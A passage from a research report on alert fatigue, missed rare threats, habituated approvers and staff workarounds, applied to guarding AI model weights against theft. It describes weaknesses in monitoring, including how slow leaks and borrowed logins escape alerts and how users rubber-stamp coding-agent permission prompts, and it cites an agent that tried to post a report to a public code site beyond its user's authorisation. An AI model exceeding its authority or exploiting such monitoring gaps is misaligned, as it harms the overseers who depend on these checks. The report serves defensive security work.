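For model weights, the chance that an unflagged access is not a theft is always very close to 1. In the example with 26 million accesses and one theft a year, a monitoring system that catches 90% of thefts leaves about 1 theft among 260 million unflagged accesses. If it caught none, the figure would still be only 1 in 26 million. Staff can therefore learn from experience that most alerts are false, but not that their monitoring misses threats. When Anthropic's biological weapon filters were off for contractors,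 the absence of alerts apparently worried no one for eleven months.

### False alarms compared with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), published as a journal article the following year, tested whether false alarms harm people's performance more than misses do. Thirty-two students, paid $9 an hour plus bonuses, used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out its value and press a key when it left a safe range, which counted as a system failure. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

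Three of the four groups had an automated aid that spoke the word "one" when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and the third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. The detection score in the table is d′, which measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings (0 means guessing).

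| Aid | Alarms in 80 trials | Detection score | Time to respond to failures with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 true | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true, 32 false | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 true | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at detecting failures than students with no aid at all. They still responded to the alarms, reporting a failure after 93% of the true ones. They apparently checked the gauge first, which made them slower, but they still wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms. The miss-prone aid did not slow responses to the few alarms it gave.

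False alarms also affected behaviour when the aid was silent. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the false-alarm group controlled the joystick worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues took this to mean that these students were watching the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure. One of their explanations is that a false alarm is obvious and annoying, so people come to distrust the whole system, whereas they may not notice a miss until later. Misses damaged only reliance in this experiment, but later results have been mixed, and in some experiments misses also weakened alarm response.

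The experiment had only about eight students per group, but the difference in detection between the two imperfect aids was large enough to be statistically significant. The comparison with no aid is less useful for protecting weights, because a student can watch one gauge unaided but nobody can read 26 million access records. The students with the miss-prone aid also caught nearly all the failures it missed, because the gauge was in front of them. An analyst has no comparable view of a theft that the software fails to flag, so misses are probably more harmful for a developer than they were in the experiment. This is a reason to be cautious about reducing false alarms by making the software less sensitive.

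Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, two of the researchers on that experiment, also reviewed earlier studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and estimated that an aid must be about 70% reliable to help at all.

A security team should not apply this threshold to its alerts, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases the aid classifies correctly, including those where it raises no alarm. Suppose an aid catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 25% of normal readings. If half of all trials contain a failure, 75% of its alarms are true. If only 1 trial in 1,000 contains a failure, the aid is still 75% reliable, but just 0.3% of its alarms are true. The hypothetical monitoring system for weights is right about 99.9% of the time, yet almost all its alerts are false. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but an analyst could not work out from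 it what share of alerts would be true.

### Repeated warnings

People can respond less to an alert the more often they see it, even if it is always true. Psychologists call this habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and continued to fall after that. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) describe habituation in both brain activity and behaviour, in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

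A single session can't show whether attention recovers between exposures, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day they rated the severity of 40 warnings, seeing each one four times. Their eyes rested on about nine points per warning on the first day and about seven on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

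Brain activity and eye movements don't show whether people heed a warning, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose, installed, and ranked three apps from an online store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time or deleting photos. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many of these apps.

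At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end of the three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, even though they had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average.

This experiment is one of the closer laboratory parallels to breaking a security rule at work. The students knew the rule, and most followed it at first, but after three weeks they were breaking it nearly half the time. An approver who reads the first fifty access requests carefully could likewise become less careful with later ones.

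However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition. Only 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so most were in effect false alarms. Installing a forbidden app also had no visible consequence, because the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe. Some students may have noticed every forbidden permission and decided it didn't matter. The eye-tracking results make it likely that inattention played a part, but they come from different people in a very different setting.

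Vance and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing some of the students warnings that changed each time, with different colours, symbols or animations. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. These students started at the same 87% and ended at 76%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that seeing 50 more warnings cut the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 74% with the fixed design and by about 45% with the changing one. A break of at least a day roughly doubled the odds of rejection for both groups. Three weeks is too short to show whether an analyst would still notice the changes after a year.

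People who see a message repeatedly can also miss a change in its wording. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. Requests for access to weights are likely to arrive on a standard form, where a bad request differs from a good one by a few words. Changing the form's appearance when a request is unusual, such as when it names a destination that nobody has used before, would probably be more useful than changing its colours at random. Random changes might keep an approver more alert, but they carry no information about the request.

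### Rare targets

Even an analyst who reads every alert may fail to recognise a theft. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

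The effect is stronger for even rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In the weights example, the share of alerts that are real thefts is more than 40 times smaller than 0.15%. Extending the trend that far would be guesswork, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse.

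Training and expertise do not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in security officers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, experts in a breast screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. These experts knew that a mistake could be fatal, so high stakes alone evidently do not keep people from missing things.

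*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people miss rare targets because they are worse at telling them from other objects or because they need more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. The true increase may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

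OpenAI's on-call staff may have made an error of this kind in June 2026, when they traced suspicious activity to its source but let the run continue. One decision can't show that the rarity of real incidents influenced them.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants were told after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. An analyst who closes a long series of alerts as harmless, and is never corrected, in effect gets much the same feedback.

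### Planted targets and other remedies

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these attempts. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Making them wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Filming them improved detection in general, but the effect remained.

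Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried it along with six other measures, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven improved the detection of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher did help. The same uncertainty applies to two-person control, because bad requests for access are as rare for the second employee as for the first.

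The measure that worked for Wolfe's group was inserting bursts of searches with many targets and telling people how they had done on those searches, but it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues tested a version that would be easier to use at work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards where the T had been. Others got the extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms remained rare.

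Later experiments in the same paper showed why planting extra targets worked. The extra targets made people think targets were more common, which mattered more than the feedback. They also drew people's eyes towards objects that looked like the planted targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter did little to help them find the other.

A developer could plant fake alerts for the same purpose, as well as for the deterrent effect described in the previous section. The fakes would have to resemble real thefts closely, because an analyst who keeps finding planted bulk transfers to an unknown server may get better at spotting those while still missing a slow leak through an approved channel. The frequency of fakes also matters. With the scattered extra displays, a quarter of the displays Becker's students saw contained a target. Planting 1 alert in 50, as in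 the earlier example, would bring the share to only 2%.

Many countries already require airports to use software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. Authorities have used it mainly to train screeners and check their performance. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Double screening is a demanding comparison, because the second reader may catch some of the cancers that the first would miss.

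### The distance from an alert queue

The experiments differ greatly in how often an alarm, warning or image contained something real.

| Setting | People | Share that were real | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss and colleagues | 138 students | 25% to 75% of alarms | Two blocks of a task |
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm group | About 8 students | 56% of alarms | 80 trials of 30 seconds |
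| Vance and colleagues, phone experiment | 102 students | 37% of warnings | 15 weekdays |
| Becker and colleagues, without planted targets | 102 students | 10% of displays | 250 displays |
| Mitroff and Biggs, rarest items | Players of a phone game | Under 0.15% of searches, per item | Millions of searches in total |
| Invented example for weights | 26 analysts | 0.003% of alerts | Years |

The alarm-response studies are the least similar to weight security. Bliss and colleagues found that people responded less often when alarms were less reliable, over a range of 25% to 75% reliability. If that pattern continues, alerts that are almost all false should reduce responses at least as much. But people may handle such alerts quite differently. An analyst who never expects to find a theft might treat each alert as paperwork and complete it conscientiously because a manager reviews the notes, whereas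 the students in these studies had no manager or procedure to follow.

Using students weakens some findings more than others. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in the low-prevalence effect. The phone experiment included no such comparison, and its students, whose main incentives were course credit and up to $40, had less reason to take the rule seriously than an engineer who could be fired for breaking it. They also had less reason to break it, because choosing another app took a moment, while refusing a request for weights can delay a colleague's work by a day.

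Time per decision also differs. Dixon's students had half a minute per trial and also had to control a joystick. Becker's students could look at each display for as long as they liked, but took only about three seconds on average to decide that it contained no T. An analyst can spend two hours on one alert, consult other records and ask the employee for an explanation. A longer investigation should catch some thefts that a glance would miss, but only if something about the alert makes the analyst keep looking after the first minute.

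## How alerts and approval requests are handled at work

Security analysts, programmers and nurses deal with unreliable alerts for years. Measurements from their workplaces show what the alerts consist of, how often people act on them, and what people do to make them stop. None of these measurements comes from a team that guards model weights, although an AI developer has published figures on approvals in its own coding tool.

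### What analysts mean by a false positive

Many organisations send their security alerts to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the network and decides which alerts need action. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of their centre's alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". That figure is one person's estimate, and estimates varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, another in 50 of every 200.

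Some interviewees used "false positive" for two different things. One was an alert caused by a detector's mistake. For example, a customer of one centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts could not switch the rule off because attackers use that command.

In the other, which one interviewee called a benign trigger, the detector is right but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will raise alerts throughout a company that has decided to keep using them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "99%" were benign triggers.

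Alerts about model weights would probably be much the same. A rule that reports any transfer of several terabytes would be correct every time, but nearly all of the transfers would be researchers moving saved copies of models for work. Knowing which transfers were planned would help analysts more than a more accurate detector, which would not reduce these alerts. Interviewees often lacked this kind of information. One centre investigated a flood of strange traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team at the next desk did not know about it either.

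An insider who steals weights can also supply a legitimate explanation, because they may have valid credentials and a real project that requires access. When OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to a hacking evaluation, they treated it much like an alert with a harmless cause.

The analysts' employers also influenced how they handled alerts. Firms that monitor other companies' networks can be fined or have their reputation damaged if they miss something, so their analysts passed on a great many doubtful alerts to customers. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards dismissing alerts quickly. A developer that outsourced its monitoring could have both problems.

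These interviews are weak evidence of how often analysts skip alerts, because managers helped arrange them, one centre had several staff interviewed together, and few people would admit to negligence in that setting. But the interviews help explain a result that seems to contradict the cry-wolf effect. In an earlier study by Kokulu and others, staff at security operations centres did not regard false positives as a serious problem, yet 14 of 20 respondents to the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues said their tools often produced false positives. Analysts who consider most alerts correct but unimportant may keep trusting the detector, even though they learn that alerts rarely require action.

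### One centre's alerts, counted

Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts for their paper *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The alerts came from the nine-person security operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The researchers worked with the centre's analysts to identify the causes of the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

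| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% figure overstates the odds, because one of the three successful attacks produced 1,101 of their 1,114 alerts. The other two produced 13 between them, or about 1 in every 1.1 million alerts overall.

The noisy attack began one morning in November 2021, when an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. At 3.44 a.m. the server started probing other computers, which set off the first alert. An analyst cut the server off at 7.11 a.m., nearly three and a half hours later. By then the server had set off about 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours.

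Staffing may explain the delay better than the cry-wolf effect does. More attacks at this centre began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays. A developer that wants to know whether its analysts have stopped paying attention should therefore compare response times within the same shift.

In the quiet attack closest to an insider case, somebody used an internal account to mine Bitcoin on the centre's computers, against its policy. The centre caught it, although it set off only one of that day's 24,921 alerts. The staff had written a rule specifically for this activity after an earlier incident, in which an intruder mined cryptocurrency without setting off any alert. So people can find one real alert among tens of thousands if the rule behind it is narrow enough.

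The centre itself created much of the noise. Outside firms hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and another 2.6 million alerts reported logging failures. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security staff had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

Network alerts failed to expose 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In all four, the intruder used a compromised account. The account's owner or another user reported two of these attacks. An insider who copies files with a valid login is more like these intruders than like one who sets off alerts.

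Yang and colleagues warn that one centre cannot represent all centres. The centre they studied guards a partly open research network, which attracts more failed attacks than a closed cluster for model weights would. The share of benign triggers might be even higher on a closed cluster, because few outsiders could reach it.

### How many bad warnings programmers tolerate

Google has set a numerical limit on unhelpful warnings. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues) describes a system that checks programmers' code for likely mistakes and posts warnings while a colleague reviews the code. A warning counts as an "effective false positive" if the programmer chooses not to act on it, even if it is technically correct. The benign triggers in a security operations centre are also false positives by this definition.

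Each warning from Google's static analysis tools has a "not useful" button, along with buttons to request or apply a fix. Google measures each check's "not useful" rate as a share of all clicks on these buttons. In 2014, Google put a check on probation if its rate reached 10% and might switch it off if the rate passed 25%. The rate across all checks was typically about 5%. By 2018, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Google disabled any check above 10% until its author improved it.

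Google adopted these limits after several failures. In 2006 it began listing warnings from FindBugs, a program that detects bugs, on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed only 640, although many of the rest described real bugs. Later, Google found that its programmers also ignored warnings from the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. It converted the most reliable warnings into errors that stop the code from compiling, and required that these errors practically never be wrong.

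The 10% limit is a management rule, so it does not show exactly when programmers lose patience. Sadowski and colleagues also admit that people may ignore a bad warning without clicking anything, which would make the true share of unhelpful warnings higher.

The same limit would eliminate nearly every alert about weights, since 90% of alerts were false even in the most favourable version of the earlier example. Google can drop a noisy check because it can usually fix a missed bug after release, but an AI developer cannot recall stolen weights.

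The people who write a security team's detection rules may never have to answer the alerts, and they are blamed for missed attacks, so they have little reason to limit false alarms. An AI developer could address this by copying Google. There, if a check raises too many false alarms, the person who wrote it has to fix it or have it removed.

Some alerts only need clearer wording. About once a week, a programmer at Google complained that one of the company's checks was wrong. The check was right every time, but the programmers had misunderstood it. The team rewrote the message to state the rule directly, and the complaints stopped. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed similarly distrusted commercial products that raised an alert without giving a usable reason.

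### Approval requests from coding agents

Approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are more like two-person control than alert queues are. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the commands were safe and users refused the other 3%, their judgement would be perfect. Testing their judgement requires planting bad requests, which Anthropic did through a research vendor. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

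Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If two people reviewing access requests each approved bad requests as often as the average tester approved dangerous commands (86.4%), and judged independently, they would both approve about 75% of bad requests (0.864²).

Real approvers probably refuse more dangerous commands than these testers did. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who rushed. Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers refused only 13.6% of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the rate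 among real approvers would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole piece of work, and reject 39% of these plans. Many of those rejections must be about taste or technique rather than safety, but they show that people do read some requests. A plan arrives less often than a permission prompt, and the user cares how it turns out. A developer could make requests for weights more like plans by asking staff to approve a whole project's access, with its purpose, destination and end date, instead of dozens of separate logins. However, one careless approval would then expose more.

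### Hospital monitors and browser warnings

Hospitals have had this problem for longer. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms warning of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false.

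True alarms often required no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were triggered by episodes too short to treat. The hospital also added to the noise by setting monitors to beep for several conditions that the manufacturer had left as silent text.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded. They cite a patient's death, publicised in 2010, after repeated alarms for a low heart rate that none of the staff on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators attributed this partly to alarm fatigue, or desensitisation to alarms. But nurses clearly still respond to some alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, reports that nurses in intensive care spend 35% of their working hours reacting to them. People may have a stronger reason to respond when an alarm concerns a patient nearby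 than when it concerns an entry in a log.

Whether users heed a web browser's warning depends heavily on how it is presented. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, and users clicked through 33% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

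The difference between the two kinds of warning fits the cry-wolf effect, but the difference between the browsers needs another explanation. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. This makes the browsers harder to compare, because someone who regularly used a site with a faulty certificate would count once in Firefox and many times in Chrome.

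When Google redesigned Chrome's security warning to steer users towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Access requests could similarly make refusal the easy option by requiring approvers to type the destination of the files. This would slow down every legitimate request, so a developer should reserve it for the few that would let weights leave their usual servers.

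Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled users ignored browser warnings more often, which is discouraging for a company with many engineers. However, they inferred skill partly from whether people used test versions of their browsers, and those users may have had better reasons to think a warning was false.

### From slow responses to disabled controls

Someone who closes an alert without reading it misses only that alert, but muting it hides all the later ones too, and disabling the control may remove it for everyone. Each step can seem sensible at the time. Suppose a developer's backup of its weights sets off an alert every night. An analyst checks each one for a month, then starts closing them on sight, and finally writes an exception for the backup account. The exception saves time, but someone who steals that account's password could then copy the weights without setting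 off the alert.

Claude Code's users have taken all of these steps. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules allowed nearly as much in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. These figures are snapshots, so they do not prove that users who click reflexively go on to mute the prompts and then turn them off. But Gusto, which uses the tool, reported that tiredness with the prompts was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

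Drew and colleagues say that hospital staff sometimes silence alarms at a central desk without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* links high rates of false alarms to staff inappropriately turning alarms off.

Muting warnings can also hide faults in the tool that produces them, as Google found when it stopped letting individual programmers filter theirs. A checker for C++ code had been examining files written in another language, Objective-C. The programmers who worked on those files had hidden all the checker's results, so the people who could have fixed the mistake did not hear about it. Security staff who mute a noisy alert may likewise hide the only sign that its rule is broken.

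Months before intruders stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the company had installed a $1.6 million system for detecting malicious software. The system detected the intruders' software and alerted Target's security centre in Bangalore, which passed the alert to the centre in Minneapolis. Nobody in Minneapolis acted on it. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

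Alahmadi and colleagues describe this setting as common, because false alarms make security teams reluctant to let a machine take any action that might interrupt business. They speculate that distrust may also explain why the Minneapolis team did not act. If they are right, false alarms made Target's staff unwilling to let the system act alone, and then led the people responsible for responding to distrust its alert.

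A bandwidth cap on weights could fail in the same way. If it keeps interrupting legitimate transfers, engineers will press for it to send alerts instead of blocking the data, and the protection will then depend on whoever reads the alerts. The developer can resist this pressure by making exceptions narrow and temporary. For example, an exception for the backup account could cover only its usual destination, size and hour, and expire after three months. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code similarly keeps users' narrow exceptions but suspends those broad enough to let almost any command through.

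### Ways to lighten the load

The most direct remedy is to tune the rules so that they raise fewer useless alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions to a problem that bad rules create. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had more respect for alerts from rules they had written for their own network. For model weights, an equivalent rule would compare each large transfer with a list of planned ones. An insider who can add entries to the list could defeat the rule, so somebody else should control the list.

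Blocking can replace some alerts. From late 2020, the Illinois centre automatically blocked the addresses behind certain kinds of alert, which dealt with 45% of the total. That still left about 13,800 alerts a day, or roughly 1,500 for each of its nine staff. Blocking works best against outsiders, whom a centre can block with little disruption. Blocking an employee who is moving weights for a legitimate reason stops their work.

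Merging duplicate alerts reduces the count further but can destroy evidence. The Illinois centre's software combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. To identify more targets, they had to search much larger connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

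Merging alerts could help catch a thief who takes weights slowly. A single alert reporting two terabytes sent to one destination looks suspicious, even though each of the two thousand one-gigabyte transfers behind it may look harmless. For this to work, the merged alert has to keep the total, the destination and the account, and the software has to add up transfers over weeks as well as hours.

Giving each alert an owner can prevent the shirking that Sagan described. In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI describes using AI agents to match security problems to the teams responsible. It reports that the teams accepted 90.6% of these assignments, but notes that assigning a problem does not mean anyone has acknowledged it. At Target, the alert reached a team that could have acted but did not. An owner therefore also needs a deadline, and someone else has to take over when the owner misses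 it.

OpenAI's agents also sort the problems before people see them. The company reports that the agents identified 37% as duplicates and then tried to reproduce the rest in isolated copies of its systems, after which the false positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI published these figures to promote this way of working and its products, and it did not say how many problems the agents examined or what share of real ones they wrongly dismissed. It does acknowledge early trouble, including severity ratings that changed with the wording of the agents' instructions.

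The low error rate would probably not carry over to alerts about access to weights. OpenAI's figures concern software vulnerabilities, and an agent can test a suspected vulnerability by trying to exploit it. It can't run a similar test to find out whether an employee copied a file in order to steal it. That depends on what the employee was authorised to do and why they copied the file, so the agent may have to ask someone.

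Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code sometimes misjudges what a user has authorised. In an early evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People who approve requests for model weights face a similar question when a project is genuine but does not need a full copy of the model.

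An error rate of 0.4% would also be too high for an alert queue. With the 26 million yearly accesses in the earlier example, it would produce about 104,000 false alerts a year. Such errors do little harm when an agent encounters them, because it usually just tries another approach, but an analyst might spend two hours on each false alert.

Automation is more promising where the rule needs little judgement. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the employee for a decision. But users can still send the data by leaving the automated mode or running the command themselves, so the check does little to prevent deliberate theft, though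 it protects against mistakes by a careless agent or a hurried employee.

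## Surveys, interviews and workplace trials on breaking security rules

Researchers usually have to ask employees why they break security rules, because records of clicks and closed alerts show what people did but rarely why. These records also miss anything outside the monitored system. But employees may hide a breach, forget it, or never have realised that a rule applied. A smaller group of studies measures behaviour directly, mostly by sending staff fake phishing messages and counting how many fall for them.

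### Home-made security

In a late-1990s questionnaire about passwords, half of the office workers who responded said they wrote theirs down. One employee blamed a rule that made them change passwords every month. Another used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that those colleagues would get the blame for any problem.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse studied security rules of all kinds by analysing 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with British and American staff of a large multinational company. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many still broke rules, often adding a precaution of their own. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted the copy.

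Kirlappos and colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the arrangements that security-conscious employees devise when they believe they cannot follow the official policy, usually without the security team's knowledge. For example, a researcher who copies weights to private storage might lock the folder to everyone else and delete the copy a week later. These precautions would keep out curious colleagues but not an intruder who had taken over the researcher's account, and the copy might not be covered by the company's logging and bandwidth cap.

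Slow access was a common cause of rule-breaking. Thirty-eight employees said they sometimes had to make their own arrangements because IT support was slow or access took a long time to set up, and 13 mentioned people using a colleague's login while they waited. One new team member got access after about four months, shortly before leaving. At an AI developer, a borrowed login would bypass two-person control without anyone approving a bad request, because the second employee had approved access for the login's owner. The log would also show the wrong person. A developer can easily measure how long its approvals take, and long waits are a reason to suspect that staff share logins.

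Line managers often decided what the rules meant in practice. Twenty-nine employees said their managers were responsible for access to data, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees felt that the company ignored the security problems they reported. Some OpenAI staff had the same complaint. Colleagues sometimes improved compliance. One employee had got used to locking the computer because a teammate would turn the screen upside down if it was left unlocked.

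The interviewees were among the first 120 people to answer an advertisement in the company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues, or been more annoyed by it. The interviewers asked about the rules but did not press anyone to admit breaking them, so the 13 people who mentioned borrowed logins may not include everyone who had used one. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis (2016) extended the work to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations, which makes it less likely that shadow security was peculiar to one company.

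### Workarounds in hospitals

Hospital staff break computer security rules openly. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They concluded that workarounds were the norm, that in most places nobody punished or even noticed them, and that newcomers often learned them as correct practice.

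Some workarounds took little effort. Whole hospital units shared a password taped to the device it unlocked. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged people out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so no session would expire.

One physician's dictation system timed out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that these logins took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, which implies close to 90 of them. Anthropic's hourly limit on privileged sessions is less strict, so a developer should expect less resistance to it.

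Workarounds can also make records misleading. One large city hospital required doctors to sign death certificates with a digital thumbprint, but the thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor, so that doctor signed for everyone's patients. An auditor who checked only for valid thumbprints would have found perfect compliance. For this reason, Koppel and colleagues argue that investigators have to watch and interview staff as well as study logs. Shared credentials can also hide deliberate misconduct, as when a hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports.

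Koppel and colleagues collected examples of workarounds but did not measure how often each occurred, so "the norm" is their judgement. Clinicians also have a better excuse than most employees, because a patient can die while they are locked out of a supply room. Being locked out of a server usually just delays an experiment. But urgency does not explain every workaround, since clinicians offered their logged-in computers to the next person as a "professional courtesy" even during security training sessions.

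### Two weeks of broken rules

A daily survey gives people less time to forget what they did. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, asked remote workers from many industries about their stress and compliance on each of ten working days during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Employees as a source of security issues in times of change*, their journal article on the study, reports a sample of 333 people.

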